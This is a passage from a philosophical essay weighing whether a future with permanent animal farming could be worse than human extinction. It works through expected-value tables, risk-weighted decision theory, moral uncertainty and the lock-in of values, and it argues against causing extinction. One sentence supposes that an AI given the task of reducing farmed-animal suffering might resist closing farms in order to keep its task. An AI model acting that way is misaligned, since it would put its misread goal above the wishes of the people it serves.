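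This requires people to attach unusual importance to farming itself. Most meat-eaters want the food and pay little attention to how the animals live. Once they had enough food, they would have no reason to use the energy of whole stars to farm more animals. Permanent farming on some scale is therefore quite plausible, especially on Earth, but it seems unlikely to take up enough of a spacefaring civilisation's resources to outweigh everything else the civilisation does. On views that limit how good a future can be but not how bad, a few farmed planets can still be enough to make the future worse than one with no value, as the earlier comparison showed.

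### Farms as a sign of how other minds will be treated

*Intergalactic Torture Chambers* also asks what hope digital beings have in a society that can't treat biological ones with compassion. The essay gives no evidence that the two kinds of treatment are linked. But if farming's persistence does predict how a civilisation will treat everyone without power, it matters far more than farming's share of resources suggests.

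Suppose half of all possible civilisations care about other minds and half are indifferent, and that animal farming survives in 10% of those that care and 60% of those that don't. On these invented figures, learning that a civilisation still has farms would be strong evidence that it is indifferent, raising the probability from 50% to 86%.

The end of animal farming may be much less reassuring, because even an indifferent civilisation will usually switch to substitutes if they become cheap. Suppose farming ends in 90% of indifferent civilisations and 99% of those that care. Learning that it has ended then lowers the probability of indifference only from 50% to 48%. If a society stopped farming hens because cultivated chicken was cheaper, that doesn't show how it would treat a mind it could profit from exploiting.

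Digital workers could be in much the same position as farmed animals. Their owners would decide how many to create, what they were like and when to switch them off, and customers would never have to see them. An important difference is that some digital minds could explain what was happening to them and argue for their rights. People might listen to a digital copy of a human friend while ignoring a silent program that runs a warehouse. Erich Grunewald observed in Tremlett's thread that people have probably come to treat pets and working animals better while industrial farming has grown. Kindness to one kind of animal evidently doesn't always extend to another, and the same could be true of digital minds.

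Wild animals are a harder case because people may harm them out of affection. Someone who hates factory farming might love forests and want to see them on other planets. If most wild lives are bad, this person's plans could cause more suffering than a farmer's. Eckerström Liedholm points out that the number of wild animals could grow far more than it could shrink, since people can't reduce it below zero on Earth but could seed a great many planets with life. He is very uncertain whether wild animals' experiences are good or bad overall, but thinks bad is somewhat more likely.

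Eckerström Liedholm cites surveys in which people express some concern for both farmed and wild animals, but he finds attitudes less favourable towards wild animals, especially those that people regard as pests or find hard to relate to, such as rats and flies. A campaign that closed every farm by appealing to the cruelty of cages might not change these attitudes, because wild animals don't live in cages. Persuading people to care about suffering wherever it occurs would do more for wild animals and digital minds, even if it took longer to close the farms.

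## If a future can be worse than nothing, is human survival still worth protecting?

Nobody today can choose between a farming future and an empty universe. People who stop a pandemic from killing everyone leave many futures possible, some wonderful and some terrible, but can't choose which one happens. Protecting survival is therefore a gamble, and someone who is sure that a farming future would be worse than nothing can still think the gamble is worth taking.

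Suppose, with invented figures, that three things could happen if humanity survives. Extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1.

| Future | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farming future | 10% | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Very good future | 30% | 0.8 | +0.24 |
| Mediocre future | 60% | 0.05 | +0.03 |
| Survival as a whole | | | +0.22 |

Survival is worth having here, even though one of the three futures is far worse than extinction. If the farming future were ten times as bad, at −5, it would contribute −0.5, and survival as a whole would be worth −0.23. Survival would be worth zero if the farming future were worth −2.7.

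The probability of the farming future matters just as much. If the other two futures stay in the same proportions, they are worth 0.3 on average. A farming future at −0.5 then makes the expected value of survival negative only if its probability exceeds 37.5%, but at −5 a probability of 6% is enough. Two people who agree about how likely permanent farming is can therefore disagree about whether survival has positive expected value, because one of them thinks the farms would be much worse.

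### Do people create more good than harm?

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) based one estimate of the value of survival on a future in which people much like us settle other planets and take farmed and wild animals with them. The total was positive when they weighted each animal by its neuron count, but negative when they used the square root of that count, because suffering wild animals then outweighed happy people. They had little confidence in their other assumptions and warned that changing them could reverse either result.

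Brauner and Grosse-Holz's second approach starts from what future people will want for others. These wishes could match the ones we would have after long reflection, be the exact opposite, or concern things we think have no value. They think the opposite case is very unlikely, because there are countless things to want and only a few are the reverse of what we want. If future people have powerful technology and their wishes agree with ours even slightly more often than they oppose ours, the intended effects of their actions should be good on balance.

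MacAskill makes a similar argument in *What We Owe the Future*. People often produce things because they are good, but rarely because they are bad. Sadists are rare, and most people who do harm have other aims. So we should expect far more effort to go into creating the best futures than the worst.

MacAskill's argument is a good reason to think that a future designed for misery is much less likely than one designed for happiness. But misery can also be a by-product of something people want, and his argument gives no reason to think that kind of future is unlikely. In farming, for example, nobody builds a chicken shed to make chickens suffer, but they suffer enormously anyway.

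Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that side effects could outweigh intended effects, as they sometimes have in the past. They answer that a small amount of deliberate kindness might outweigh a lot of harm. A mind designed to be happy would probably contain far more happiness than a working mind contains suffering, for the same resources. Suppose a civilisation spends 1% of its resources on happy minds and the other 99% does one unit of harm per unit of resources. The total is positive if each unit spent on happy minds does more than 99 units of good. That could well be possible, but it would happen only if the civilisation wanted to create happy minds.

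Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, is much less hopeful in *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022). Anthis points out that humanity's progress has mostly benefited a narrow range of beings, so it may be weak evidence of how people will treat digital minds. Beings who can suffer may also have no power to protect themselves. People could plausibly create such beings deliberately, for war games, dangerous labour, experiments or revenge.

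He lists farming as evidence on both sides. The suffering is arguably unintended, which suggests that good intentions matter less than optimists think. But people could end it and choose not to, so one might also call it intended. I don't think the label matters much, because a caged hen is no better off if her owner would have preferred a cheaper method that didn't hurt her.

Anthis scores every argument he can find for and against, then combines the scores in several ways. The total is highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. He asks readers to treat all such estimates with great skepticism. The scores are one person's judgements, and several of his arguments overlap, but the scores show that a careful person can weigh the same considerations as Brauner and Grosse-Holz and reach the opposite conclusion.

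Brauner and Grosse-Holz offer two further arguments to people like Anthis. The first is that someone who expects humans to fill space with misery should probably expect other civilisations to do worse, since our reflective values are more likely to resemble those of our descendants than those of aliens. A future without humans might then also be worse than nothing. The second is that future people might discover suffering elsewhere in the universe and relieve it. This is very speculative, and it would count in favour of survival only if they cared enough to help.

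### Could survivors put things right?

The argument from option value supports protecting human survival because extinction is permanent and would leave no one to change course. Option value is the value of leaving a decision to people with better knowledge. If farms are still making animals suffer in two hundred years, people may recognize that this is wrong and know more than we do about how to stop it.

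Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, so survival is worth 0 on average. If survivors could always recognise a bad future and raise its value to 0, survival would be worth +0.5 on average. If they managed this in only one out of ten bad futures, it would be worth +0.05.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz get a result closer to the second figure. In their model, the option of later deciding not to settle space has a value of 0.07 when the 90% interval for the value of the future runs from −0.9 to 0.9. To use this option well, future people would need better values or knowledge than ours, the will to give up large economic gains, and enough coordination to stop any group from setting off alone. People like that would probably have treated others decently in space anyway. Most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who wouldn't use the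 option.

A section of Rozendal's master's thesis, *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future* (2019), makes the same point and was later shared separately as *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*. Anthis goes further and calls the option value argument circular. Pessimists doubt the value of survival because they expect humanity to choose badly, so telling them that humanity will have more choices doesn't help. He adds that a civilisation spreading through space has no "off switch". He accepts that the argument is stronger for people who expect extinction soon and who will have real influence over what comes next if it doesn't happen.

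Closing farms is much easier than giving up space, because a society can close them and keep everything else. The gain could also be larger, since turning the farming future in the table into the very good one adds 1.3, while replacing it with a future of zero value adds only 0.5. But survivors have to notice the wrong, care about it and still be able to act. If the chances of these three steps are 90%, 50% and 80%, each assuming the earlier steps have happened, farming ends in 36% of cases.

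Lock-in almost eliminates the last of these chances. In a world where loyal AI systems enforce an old constitution, most people might be horrified by the farms but unable to close them. Option value can't improve a future that is already permanent. The 10% in the table is the probability that nobody ever stops the farms, so it already accounts for the chance that a campaign succeeds. Adding option value would count that chance twice.

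The argument still gives us a reason to expect fewer futures with animal farming than we would by projecting today's farms forward. The strength of this reason depends on whether people improve morally, and some are unsure that they will. In the EA Forum's *Discussion Thread* for Existential Choices Debate Week, one participant thought avoiding extinction would be bad if humanity never improved in this way and good otherwise. Lock-in destroys the option just as extinction does, so anyone who finds the argument convincing should want to prevent both.

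### How much should the worst case count?

The +0.22 in the table is an expected value, which weights each outcome only by its probability. Many people would be more cautious with stakes this high. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that lets them give bad outcomes extra weight.

To apply it, start with the value of the worst outcome. Then add each improvement on it, multiplied by some function of the probability of doing at least that well. From the farming future to the mediocre one is a step of 0.55, and there is a 90% chance of doing at least that well. From the mediocre future to the very good one is a step of 0.75, with a 30% chance. Using the plain probabilities gives the ordinary expected value, while a cautious person might square or cube them:

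- Plain: −0.5 + 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.22
- Squared: −0.5 + 0.55 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.3² = 0.01
- Cubed: −0.5 + 0.55 × 0.9³ + 0.75 × 0.3³ = −0.08

So a fairly cautious person would be almost indifferent between survival and extinction, and a more cautious one would prefer extinction, even though all three people agree on the probabilities and values.

Buchak argues that we should be very cautious when our choices mainly affect future people, because we don't know how much risk they would accept and we shouldn't impose risks they could reasonably reject. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that efforts to secure a long happy future also raise the chance of a long miserable one. He argues that if Buchak is right, people who care only about how good outcomes are should prefer extinction. His model has four futures, and he measures their value in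 years of life at a very high level of welfare.

| Future | Probability | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ |
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ |
| Extinction within a century | 1 in 100 | 10⁴ |
| Mediocre | Nearly 99% | 10¹¹ |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so survival has the higher expected value. Squaring the probabilities reduces the weight on the happy future to one in ten billion and roughly doubles the weight on the miserable one, to one in five million. With these weights, extinction ranks above survival. Mogensen reports that raising the probabilities to any power above about 1.38 gives the same result.

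Mogensen doesn't accept the conclusion. He objects to Buchak's appeal to what future people would accept, because someone who might never exist has no level of welfare in the outcomes without her, so we can't work out how good the gamble is for her. He also describes a lottery in which two cautious people would both choose one option, although the other is certain to produce more total welfare. Respecting people's attitudes to risk may therefore be part of how we should treat them, but it is a poor guide to which outcomes are better.

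His other objection is that extinction is risky too. Pettigrew's model leaves out wild animals, whatever might take our place, and the rest of the universe. On Buchak's theory, the rest of the universe matters even if nothing we do can affect it. Suppose a cautious person who squares probabilities can add either 2 units of welfare for certain, or 1 or 4 units with equal chances. The sure thing scores 2 and the gamble 1.75. Now suppose she is also unsure how much welfare exists already: 0, 5 or 10 units, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. The totals become 5.4 for the sure thing and 5.57 for the gamble, so she should take the gamble. She faces a large risk whatever she does, and the gamble adds little to it.

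The same thing happens with the farming future. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the rest of the universe is very bad, a 20% chance that it is very good, and a 60% chance that it is neutral. For the person who cubes probabilities, survival goes from 0.08 worse than extinction to about 0.09 better. When Mogensen adds a similar but vastly larger uncertainty to Pettigrew's model, survival is better than extinction even for someone who raises probabilities to the 21st power.

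This is a weakness in Pettigrew's argument, but it is an odd way to defend protecting human survival. A person who fears a future of large-scale animal farming might reasonably ask why the welfare of distant aliens should make her less afraid of it. Standard decision theory has a similar problem if, as some of its axioms seem to require, there is a limit to how strongly a rational person can prefer one outcome to another. Someone who thought the universe as a whole was terrible might then have to seek risks, while someone who thought it was wonderful would have to avoid them.

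### What if we don't know which theory is right?

Most people who think about these questions have some confidence in more than one moral theory. A common proposal is to multiply the value each theory assigns to an option by the probability that the theory is true, then add the results. This works only if the theories measure value in the same unit.

Suppose someone is 99% confident in a view on which survival is worth +0.22. She gives the other 1% to a view that agrees about good futures but puts the farming future at −1,000. Survival is worth about −100 on the second view, so the average is:

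0.99 × 0.22 + 0.01 × (−99.73) = −0.78.

A theory she thinks is almost certainly false has decided the question because it assigns the highest stakes. If she gives any credence to a lexical view, on which no finite number can represent how bad the worst suffering is, that view could outweigh every other view she considers.

One response is to rescale the theories. Mogensen describes a proposal by MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord for theories with no common unit. It stretches or shrinks each theory's scale until the options vary equally in value on all of them. If the only two options are survival and extinction, the same amount is then at stake on every theory, so the 99% outweighs the 1% and the result favors survival.

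But the two views in the example share a unit, since they agree about good futures and differ only about how bad the farms are. Rescaling would discard that difference. It seems wrong to ignore a serious possibility that something is a thousand times worse than we thought, and also wrong to let every such possibility determine what we do. I don't know of a rule that avoids both problems.

Mogensen gives another reason why uncertainty favours pessimism. Some philosophers think inequality is bad and others think it is neutral, but he knows of no plausible view on which it is good. Averaging across the theories therefore always makes inequality count somewhat against a future. Critical-level views have a similar effect. If you are 99% confident in the total view and give 1% to a view with a critical level of 0.2, you should act roughly as if the level were 0.002. This is still twice the level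 at which farmed animals' short lives outweighed human welfare in the earlier calculation, which treated the animals' lives as neutral and applied the same level to every species.

Average utilitarianism might support the opposite conclusion, because it can count adding a neutral life as an improvement. Hilary Greaves and Ord argue that average utilitarianism loses its influence once the existing population is large, since one more life then hardly changes the average but still counts in full on a critical-level view. Mogensen replies that their argument assumes we compare the two theories the same way at every population size. If we rescale them for each choice, neither can overwhelm the other.

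### Why not bring extinction about?

If someone concluded that survival has negative expected value, it would not follow that they should try to cause extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, Anthis and MacAskill disagree about how good the future is likely to be, but none of them recommends causing extinction.

The most obvious reason to protect human survival is that ending it would mean killing billions of people who want to live. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a forum post, observes that this would be a vast harm even if creating happy people had no value. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo discusses theorists who add reasons based on the value of humanity's own existence. Many people who object to animal farming do so because it uses individuals as mere means, so they can hardly approve of killing every human as a means of ending it.

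Anyone who set out to do this could also easily be mistaken. The value of survival in the first table went from +0.22 to −0.23 when one invented number changed, and nobody knows the real number. MacAskill says he isn't arguing that people should abandon common sense, especially when abstract arguments recommend something that seems plainly wrong or harmful. This advice is particularly good when the act is irreversible.

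A failed attempt to cause extinction would be dangerous too. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that many possible causes of extinction, such as nuclear war, are far more likely to cause a global catastrophe that leaves survivors. They fear that civilisation would recover with worse values and more conflict, and estimate that preventing such catastrophes has about half as much long-term value as preventing extinction. Suppose a disaster has a 5% chance of killing everyone and, if people survive, raises the chance of permanent farming from 10% to 20%. The overall chance of permanent farming is then 19%, so someone who caused the disaster to prevent that outcome would have nearly doubled its probability.

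Nearly everyone wants humanity to continue, so a movement that threatened human survival would meet resistance and make enemies of people who might otherwise have helped animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the worst futures to involve war and arms races, and this kind of conflict would make those more likely. Cooperation is more promising, because optimists and pessimists can both support a future with less cruelty.

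Even on the pessimistic numbers, there are also better ways to help animals than making extinction more likely. When the farming future is worth −5, adding one percentage point to the chance of extinction improves the expected value by only 0.0023, because extinction also prevents the good and mediocre futures. Moving one percentage point from the farming future to the mediocre one improves it by 0.0505, about 22 times as much. Campaigns against farming may not move the odds by a whole point, but anyone powerful enough to threaten civilisation would surely have some less terrible way to change how it treats animals.

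### Survival and flourishing below zero

MacAskill's survival-and-flourishing model, set out with the economist Philip Trammell in the Forethought paper on better futures, allows a similar comparison. With his illustrative figures of 0.8 for survival (S) and 0.1 for flourishing (F), removing every risk to survival would add 0.02 to the expected value of the future. Making the future as good as it could be, given survival, would add 0.72, or 36 times as much. Even raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would add as much as removing every risk to survival.

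The comparison leaves out how hard the gains are to achieve. Forethought thinks that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, but that it may also be harder. A single country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, while rules for sharing out space or protecting digital minds would often need international agreement. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think efforts against extinction are more urgent, since we know of specific risks this century and have reasonable ideas for reducing them. But if lock-in is close, improving values may be just as urgent.

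The table shows what changes if F isn't positive, with S at 0.8 throughout.

| F | Value of the future (S × F) | Effect of raising S by one point | Effect of raising F by one point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.22 | 0.176 | +0.0022 | +0.008 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.008 |
| −0.23 | −0.184 | −0.0023 | +0.008 |

Raising F helps in every row, so people who disagree about whether survival is good can still agree to work on F. Raising S helps only if F is positive. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely*, an online post about this model, says that judging projects purely by how much they raise the chance of survival won't lead to serious mistakes. That is true only in the top row. In the bottom row, a lower chance of survival gives a better result, but the calculation leaves out rights, failed attempts and other people's responses. Working on F is the sensible response there, and survival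 would be worth protecting again if F rose above zero.

Negative values also affect which kind of work on F is best. In the original example, raising the value of the very good future from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.03, slightly more than the 0.0275 from shifting five percentage points of probability from the farming future to the mediocre one. If the farming future is worth −5, the same shift adds about 0.25, and preventing that future becomes much more important than improving futures that are already good.

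MacAskill gives bad things about four to ten times as much weight as good things, to allow for moral uncertainty. He still suspects that improving good futures is usually the higher priority, though he says he is far from certain. He expects people to miss chances to do good more often than they cause bad things, and he thinks risks of vast suffering are hard to reduce.

His weights can make a large difference. Suppose the farming future's −0.5 consists of 0.5 units of good and 1 unit of bad, and the other futures contain nothing bad. With a weight of four on the bad, the farming future is worth −3.5 and survival as a whole is worth −0.08. Survival is then positive only if the chance of the farming future is below about 8%, or about 3% with a weight of ten. Someone who accepts these weights and still thinks survival is clearly good has to be fairly confident that such futures are unlikely.

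The average F can also overstate the value of the futures that people save. Forethought gives an example with two equally likely worlds. In the well-run world, F is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run world, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. The average F is 10%. But someone who prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened has a 95% chance of living in the badly run world, so the expected F of the future they saved is only 1.9%.

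If the badly run world is likely to keep its farms, F there might be −3%. With 23% in the well-run world, the average is still 10%, but the future that people save by preventing a catastrophe is worth −1.7% in expectation. MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge in a footnote that this could happen on some moral views. They also mention a counterargument, that if a given amount of computing power can achieve more than we think, AI is more dangerous, but the future it could help create is also more valuable. They find the first argument stronger but admit that this is debatable.

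In this example, how people prevent the catastrophe matters a great deal. A bunker or a stockpile saves the badly run world without improving how it is run. A treaty that makes war less likely could save it and also make its governments better at cooperating, which would give its people a better chance of ending the farms.

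## Which values should be made permanent, and which left open?

Later generations can replace a lapsed treaty with a better one, but they can't change values that have been locked in. Whoever chooses those values therefore has to worry about both leaving out something good, such as a form of happiness nobody has discovered yet, and making something terrible permanent, such as factory farming. The second error can be worse because it can make a future's value negative, rather than only lowering it towards zero.

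Suppose the best feasible future is worth 1, an empty universe is worth 0, and half the value of the best future comes from goods that people today don't recognise. A harmless society that permanently fixed today's ideals would then be worth at most 0.5. If it also missed most of the familiar goods, it might be worth 0.05. Missing goods alone could never take its value below 0, because an empty universe already lacks every good. But enough animal farms would take it below 0, because the suffering on them would exceed all the good in the rest of the civilisation.

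An error that causes harm can lose less value than one that doesn't. A society worth 0.8 that keeps a few farms, which reduce its value by 0.01, is still worth 0.79, while the harmless society at 0.05 has lost nearly all the value it could have had. So on the total view, the difference between the two errors isn't enough to show that limits on suffering should come before positive ideals. That also depends on what people know and what they would have to give up to keep the limits.

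People probably know more about what is terrible than about what is best. Someone can be unsure what the best life is and still be sure that a caged hen isn't living it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with different theories of a good life agree about health, wealth and freedom, largely because these help with almost any aim. They expect this agreement to break down as technology improves. Someone who values only pleasure might redesign minds to feel constant bliss and have hardly any wishes, while someone who values satisfied wishes would think this change removed most of the value. Both could still object to a life of constant pain.

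Fixing an ideal early can lower the expected value of the future. Suppose an ideal is worth 0.9 if it is the right one and 0.05 if it isn't. Fixing an ideal that we are 20% confident in has an expected value of 0.22. If further thought would raise our confidence to 60%, fixing an ideal afterwards has an expected value of 0.56.

A limit on suffering can be worth making permanent even if it will probably turn out to be unnecessary. Let c be the value of the goods lost because of the limit, p the chance that it prevents a permanent harm, and L the loss it would prevent. The limit is worthwhile if p × L > c. In the last section's example, the limit would replace a farming future worth −0.5 with a mediocre one worth 0.05, so L is 0.55. If c is 0.01, p only has to be above about 1.8%. If the farming future is worth −5, p only has to be above about 0.2%.

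But a badly written limit could also cause harm. If it has a chance q of doing damage M, the condition becomes p × L > c + q × M. When L and M are equal, the limit has to be more likely to prevent a disaster than to cause one. The limit would also fail to cover some wrongs, such as owning digital minds that enjoy their work, if that is wrong in itself.

### Four options

A society able to make values permanent could lock in the values it already holds, a minimal protection for all sentient beings, or only a procedure for revising values. It could also postpone the decision. The table shows how each option fares under the total view, a view that gives reducing suffering priority over creating happiness, and a view on which animals have rights.

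| Option | Total view | Suffering-focused view | Rights-based view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix today's prevailing values | Could be above or below zero, depending on moral weights, and misses most possible goods | Very bad, since farming may continue and nobody need help wild animals or digital minds | Makes an injustice permanent |
| Fix a minimal protection for all sentient beings | Good if it is cheap and well written, but doesn't create much value | The best of the four if it covers wild animals and digital minds | An improvement, but may still allow painless killing and ownership |
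| Fix only a procedure for revising values | Good if the procedure corrects mistakes, since it leaves the best futures open | Risky, because the people who vote may not care about suffering | Wrong if a vote can remove basic rights |
| Delay | Good if people learn more and nobody else locks in worse values first | Better than fixing today's values, but suffering continues meanwhile | Allows more violations now, but may avoid permanent ones |

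It isn't obvious what people value today. Dello-Iacovo (2022), in *Longtermism and Animal Farming Trajectories*, reports that 49% of Americans agree with a ban on factory farming and 47% with a ban on slaughterhouses. Yet only 3–4% of American adults say they eat vegetarian diets. Rethink Priorities found that support for making slaughterhouses illegal was 20% and 16% in two studies, and 8% when it told participants they would have to explain their choice. An AI might close factory farms or keep them open depending on whether it learned people's values from opinion polls or from their purchases.

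Past moral progress is a weak reason to trust today's values to improve by themselves. Forethought notes that many oppressed groups won better treatment partly by protesting, striking and arguing for themselves, which chickens can't do. Modern values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies or because trade rewarded conformity, and these causes may not last once advanced AI arrives. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, so the treatment of animals didn't steadily improve over the last century.

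Choosing a procedure instead of a set of values is less modest than it looks, because someone still has to decide who takes part and how their views combine. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) warns that if programmers permanently fix the rules for combining people's wishes, they have to get those rules right on the first attempt. Forethought adds that majorities might ban things that only minorities value, and that people might vote to show loyalty to a group rather than to give their best judgement. Animals don't vote under any of these arrangements, so a fair procedure among people could keep farms open indefinitely.

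A ten-year delay does little harm on views that count only totals. If farms would otherwise last a million years, ten more years of farming adds one part in 100,000 to the number of animals. The delay would therefore reduce the expected number if it lowered the chance of permanent farming by more than one in 100,000. Someone who thinks that each killing violates a right would find those ten years harder to dismiss, because about 880 billion land animals would be killed in that time.

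Delaying the choice of permanent values works only if everyone delays. *Preventing Animal Suffering Lock-in* (Singleton 2025) distinguishes steering policies, which shape new institutions from the start, from adaptation policies, which respond to problems afterwards. Singleton wants advocates to get animals included in new measures of economic progress and rules for AI before these become established. She examined writing on degrowth, a movement that rejects endless economic growth, and found that even these radical critics usually treat animals as resources for human use. If people who want to redesign the economy leave animals out of their plans, waiting for the redesign won't protect animals. Singleton concedes that early policies can be blunt and their effects hard to predict, but she thinks inaction is riskier.

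The options can also work together. Suppose a procedure has a 60% chance of leading to a future worth 0.8 and a 40% chance of leading to a future with permanent farms, worth −0.5. Its expected value is 0.28. Adding a minimal protection that turns the farming future into a mediocre one worth 0.05 raises this to 0.50. If the farming future would otherwise be worth −5, the protection raises the expected value from −1.52 to 0.50.

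The society would still have to decide whether the procedure could repeal the protection. An indifferent majority might use a power of repeal, but without one, a drafting mistake would be permanent. A compromise would make it easy to extend protection to new kinds of beings and very hard to withdraw it. But people might then permanently protect huge numbers of programs that turned out to feel nothing, leaving fewer resources for beings that do feel.

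### How a protection could backfire

A law that gives every hen more space also confirms that people may keep hens. Owners who have paid for better buildings then have a reason to defend the law against abolition. Subsidies can protect farms even more directly. American law instructs the Department of Agriculture to buy surplus farm products, so producers can earn money from meat that nobody wants. If AI systems enforced such a rule permanently, farms might keep running after everyone stopped eating their products.

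A goal that sounds kind to animals could also entrench farming. An AI whose task is to reduce the suffering of farmed animals might resist closing farms, because that would leave it no farmed animals to help. A system that misunderstood people so badly would probably be dangerous in other ways. But human lawmakers can entrench farming without any misunderstanding, simply by writing a rule for the farms they know and making it too hard to change.

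Rules that protect nature can also be bad for individual animals. The Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth gives every being a right against genetic changes that threaten its integrity or healthy functioning. Read strictly, this right could stop breeders from making farmed animals feel less pain, or stop a later society from changing wild animals' genes to relieve disease. Dello-Iacovo sees a similar danger in persuading people to leave animals alone, because they might then close farms but refuse to help a starving deer. A message about suffering could make help more acceptable, though he fears that a naive version would encourage reckless interference in ecosystems.

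The wording of a permanent rule therefore matters a great deal.

| Permanent rule | Effect on farms | Relief of wild suffering | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every farmed animal must have a decent enclosure | They may stay open | Not covered | The rule treats farming as legitimate |
| People must leave ecosystems intact | Not covered unless they damage ecosystems | Often forbidden | Disease and starvation continue |
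| Nobody may cause a sentient being severe suffering | Factory farms have to close | Allowed but not required | Someone has to judge which beings can suffer |
| Society must make total suffering as small as possible | Factory farms have to close | Required | The easiest way to comply may be to end sentient life |

The third rule is the safest of these. It doesn't depend on words such as "farm" or "livestock", which may not fit the animals and minds of the far future. Because it prohibits an act instead of setting a target, no one could obey it more fully by killing everyone. It doesn't go far enough for people who think we have a duty to relieve suffering in the wild, but it leaves later generations free to accept that duty. Later generations would also need exceptions to the rule, since painful surgery can be in an animal's interest.

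Advocates want protections to last because they have seen gains disappear. Dello-Iacovo compares this to a rubber band. If egg producers abandon cages and an industry campaign brings the cages back six years later, some hens have lived better lives but the long-term course hasn't changed. In a milder case, the reform stays but the campaigns it inspired elsewhere fail, so progress returns to its old speed from a better position. Putting a reform into law makes it harder, but not impossible, to undo. Dello-Iacovo's example is the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights since 1973.

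AI developers face the same choice of wording on a smaller scale. The reference to animal welfare in Anthropic's principles for Claude may influence how Claude answers questions about animal farming or research, but it is far from permanent. The company can revise the document, customers may dislike a model that won't explain how to cook veal, and developers may train later systems without such documents. A general concern for suffering is more likely to remain useful through these changes than an instruction about cage sizes.

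### Does it matter why the farms close?

Moral circle expansion happens when people come to take the interests of a wider range of beings seriously. It could close farms by making people care about hens. Cheap cultivated meat could also close farms, but without changing anyone's attitude to animals or digital minds.

The online post *Could it be a (bad) lock-in to replace factory farming* argues that humanity may have only one chance to end factory farming for moral reasons. Once a cheaper product has replaced meat, nobody can show that they would have given up meat for the animals' sake. The post notes that cars replaced horses on the roads, but people still breed and use horses for sport, tourism and gambling, and the idea that animals exist for our use survived. If that idea also survives the end of factory farming, other kinds of animal farming could grow. The post describes a hypothetical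 world that has replaced farmed meat but still raises a billion insects to make semiconductors. Campaigners ignore the industry while it is small, and it then becomes enormous.

In the comments, Tobias distinguished between ending factory farming and permanently changing attitudes to animals. He agreed that the second is arguably more important, but didn't see why attitudes couldn't change later. Another reader, Tejas, argued that they might change more easily then. He said people enjoy meat and often adjust their moral beliefs to excuse eating it, so they may be more willing to listen once they no longer depend on it. He also thought that replacing, say, 80% of meat wouldn't make people permanently accept other uses of animals.

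The author found this persuasive and changed the post's conclusion, which is now that advocates should speed up alternative proteins, then put much more effort into moral persuasion once consumption has fallen to perhaps a fifth of its present level. This plan keeps most of the benefit of both approaches, but if lock-in happened before the persuasion succeeded, people might have abandoned most farms without learning to care about animals.

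Dello-Iacovo's view is slightly different. He thinks technology is currently doing more than moral persuasion to end animal farming, but leans a little towards persuasion as better for the long term. Some of his evidence supports Tejas. Experiments suggest that eating meat makes people see animals as having less of a mind, so replacing meat might remove a source of bias. But a study by his own organisation, the Sentience Institute, found that awareness of animal-free food technology seemed to reduce opposition to animal farming. This is only one study, but people who expect a technical solution may feel less need to object.

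He also argues that ethical motives last longer than others. In one survey, 68% of current vegetarians and vegans mentioned animal protection as a reason for their diet, compared with 27% of those who had given it up. For health, the figures were 69% and 58%. But the gap was nearly as large for concern about the environment, at 59% and 22%. The survey is consistent with the idea that people with several reasons keep to a diet longer, and it doesn't show that concern for animals in particular is the reason that lasts.

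The history of whaling is a warning about relying on technology to protect animals. The sociologist Richard York disputes the common belief that fossil fuels saved whales by replacing whale oil. He says that fuel-powered ships made hunting cheaper, and that a new way of hardening oils created a market for whale-oil margarine. On his account, whaling declined only after it had destroyed much of the whale population. Better biotechnology could similarly replace farmed chicken but create a profitable new use for a different animal.

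The choice also depends on when lock-in might happen. Dello-Iacovo notes that if AI takes on society's values before farming ends, it will learn them from people who still farm animals. Early lock-in therefore favours whichever method closes farms sooner. With more time, changing attitudes becomes more valuable, because the AI would learn from people who care about animals in general.

Suppose, with invented figures, that moral persuasion has a 20% chance of ending farming before lock-in, and that digital minds then have an 80% chance of good treatment. The chance of both outcomes is 16%. If technology has a 60% chance of ending farming, but digital minds then have only a 40% chance of good treatment, the chance of both is 24%. On these numbers, technology does better unless the chance of good treatment that follows it is below about 27%. The worry in the original post is reasonable, but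 concern about motives has to be very strong to justify giving up a much better chance of ending farming.

### Whose wishes would an AI follow?

AI developers might build a superintelligence to do what existing humans would agree in wanting if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better, instead of choosing values themselves. Yudkowsky calls this proposal coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). For example, someone who buys cheap eggs might want the cages gone after learning how the hens live, and the machine would act on that better-informed wish. Where people's wishes would still conflict, it would not intervene. According to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, an explanatory website about AI, the proposal is much too difficult to be the goal of the first superintelligence.

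Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that the programmers should start with only the billions of humans then alive, and let the majority's extrapolated wishes decide whether to include chimpanzees in the next round. Animals would count as much as people would care about them after this extrapolation. He was trying to avoid writing his own moral opinions into the process.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that the result could be appalling. Suppose only 20% of people care about kindness even after their wishes improve. The other 80% could let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since allowing this wouldn't harm anyone in the majority. He called this "a real possibility", but didn't want to add a rule against it, because each extra rule brings another chance of error and might exclude something wiser than its author. The programmers could instead refuse to start the machine,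 or appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome.

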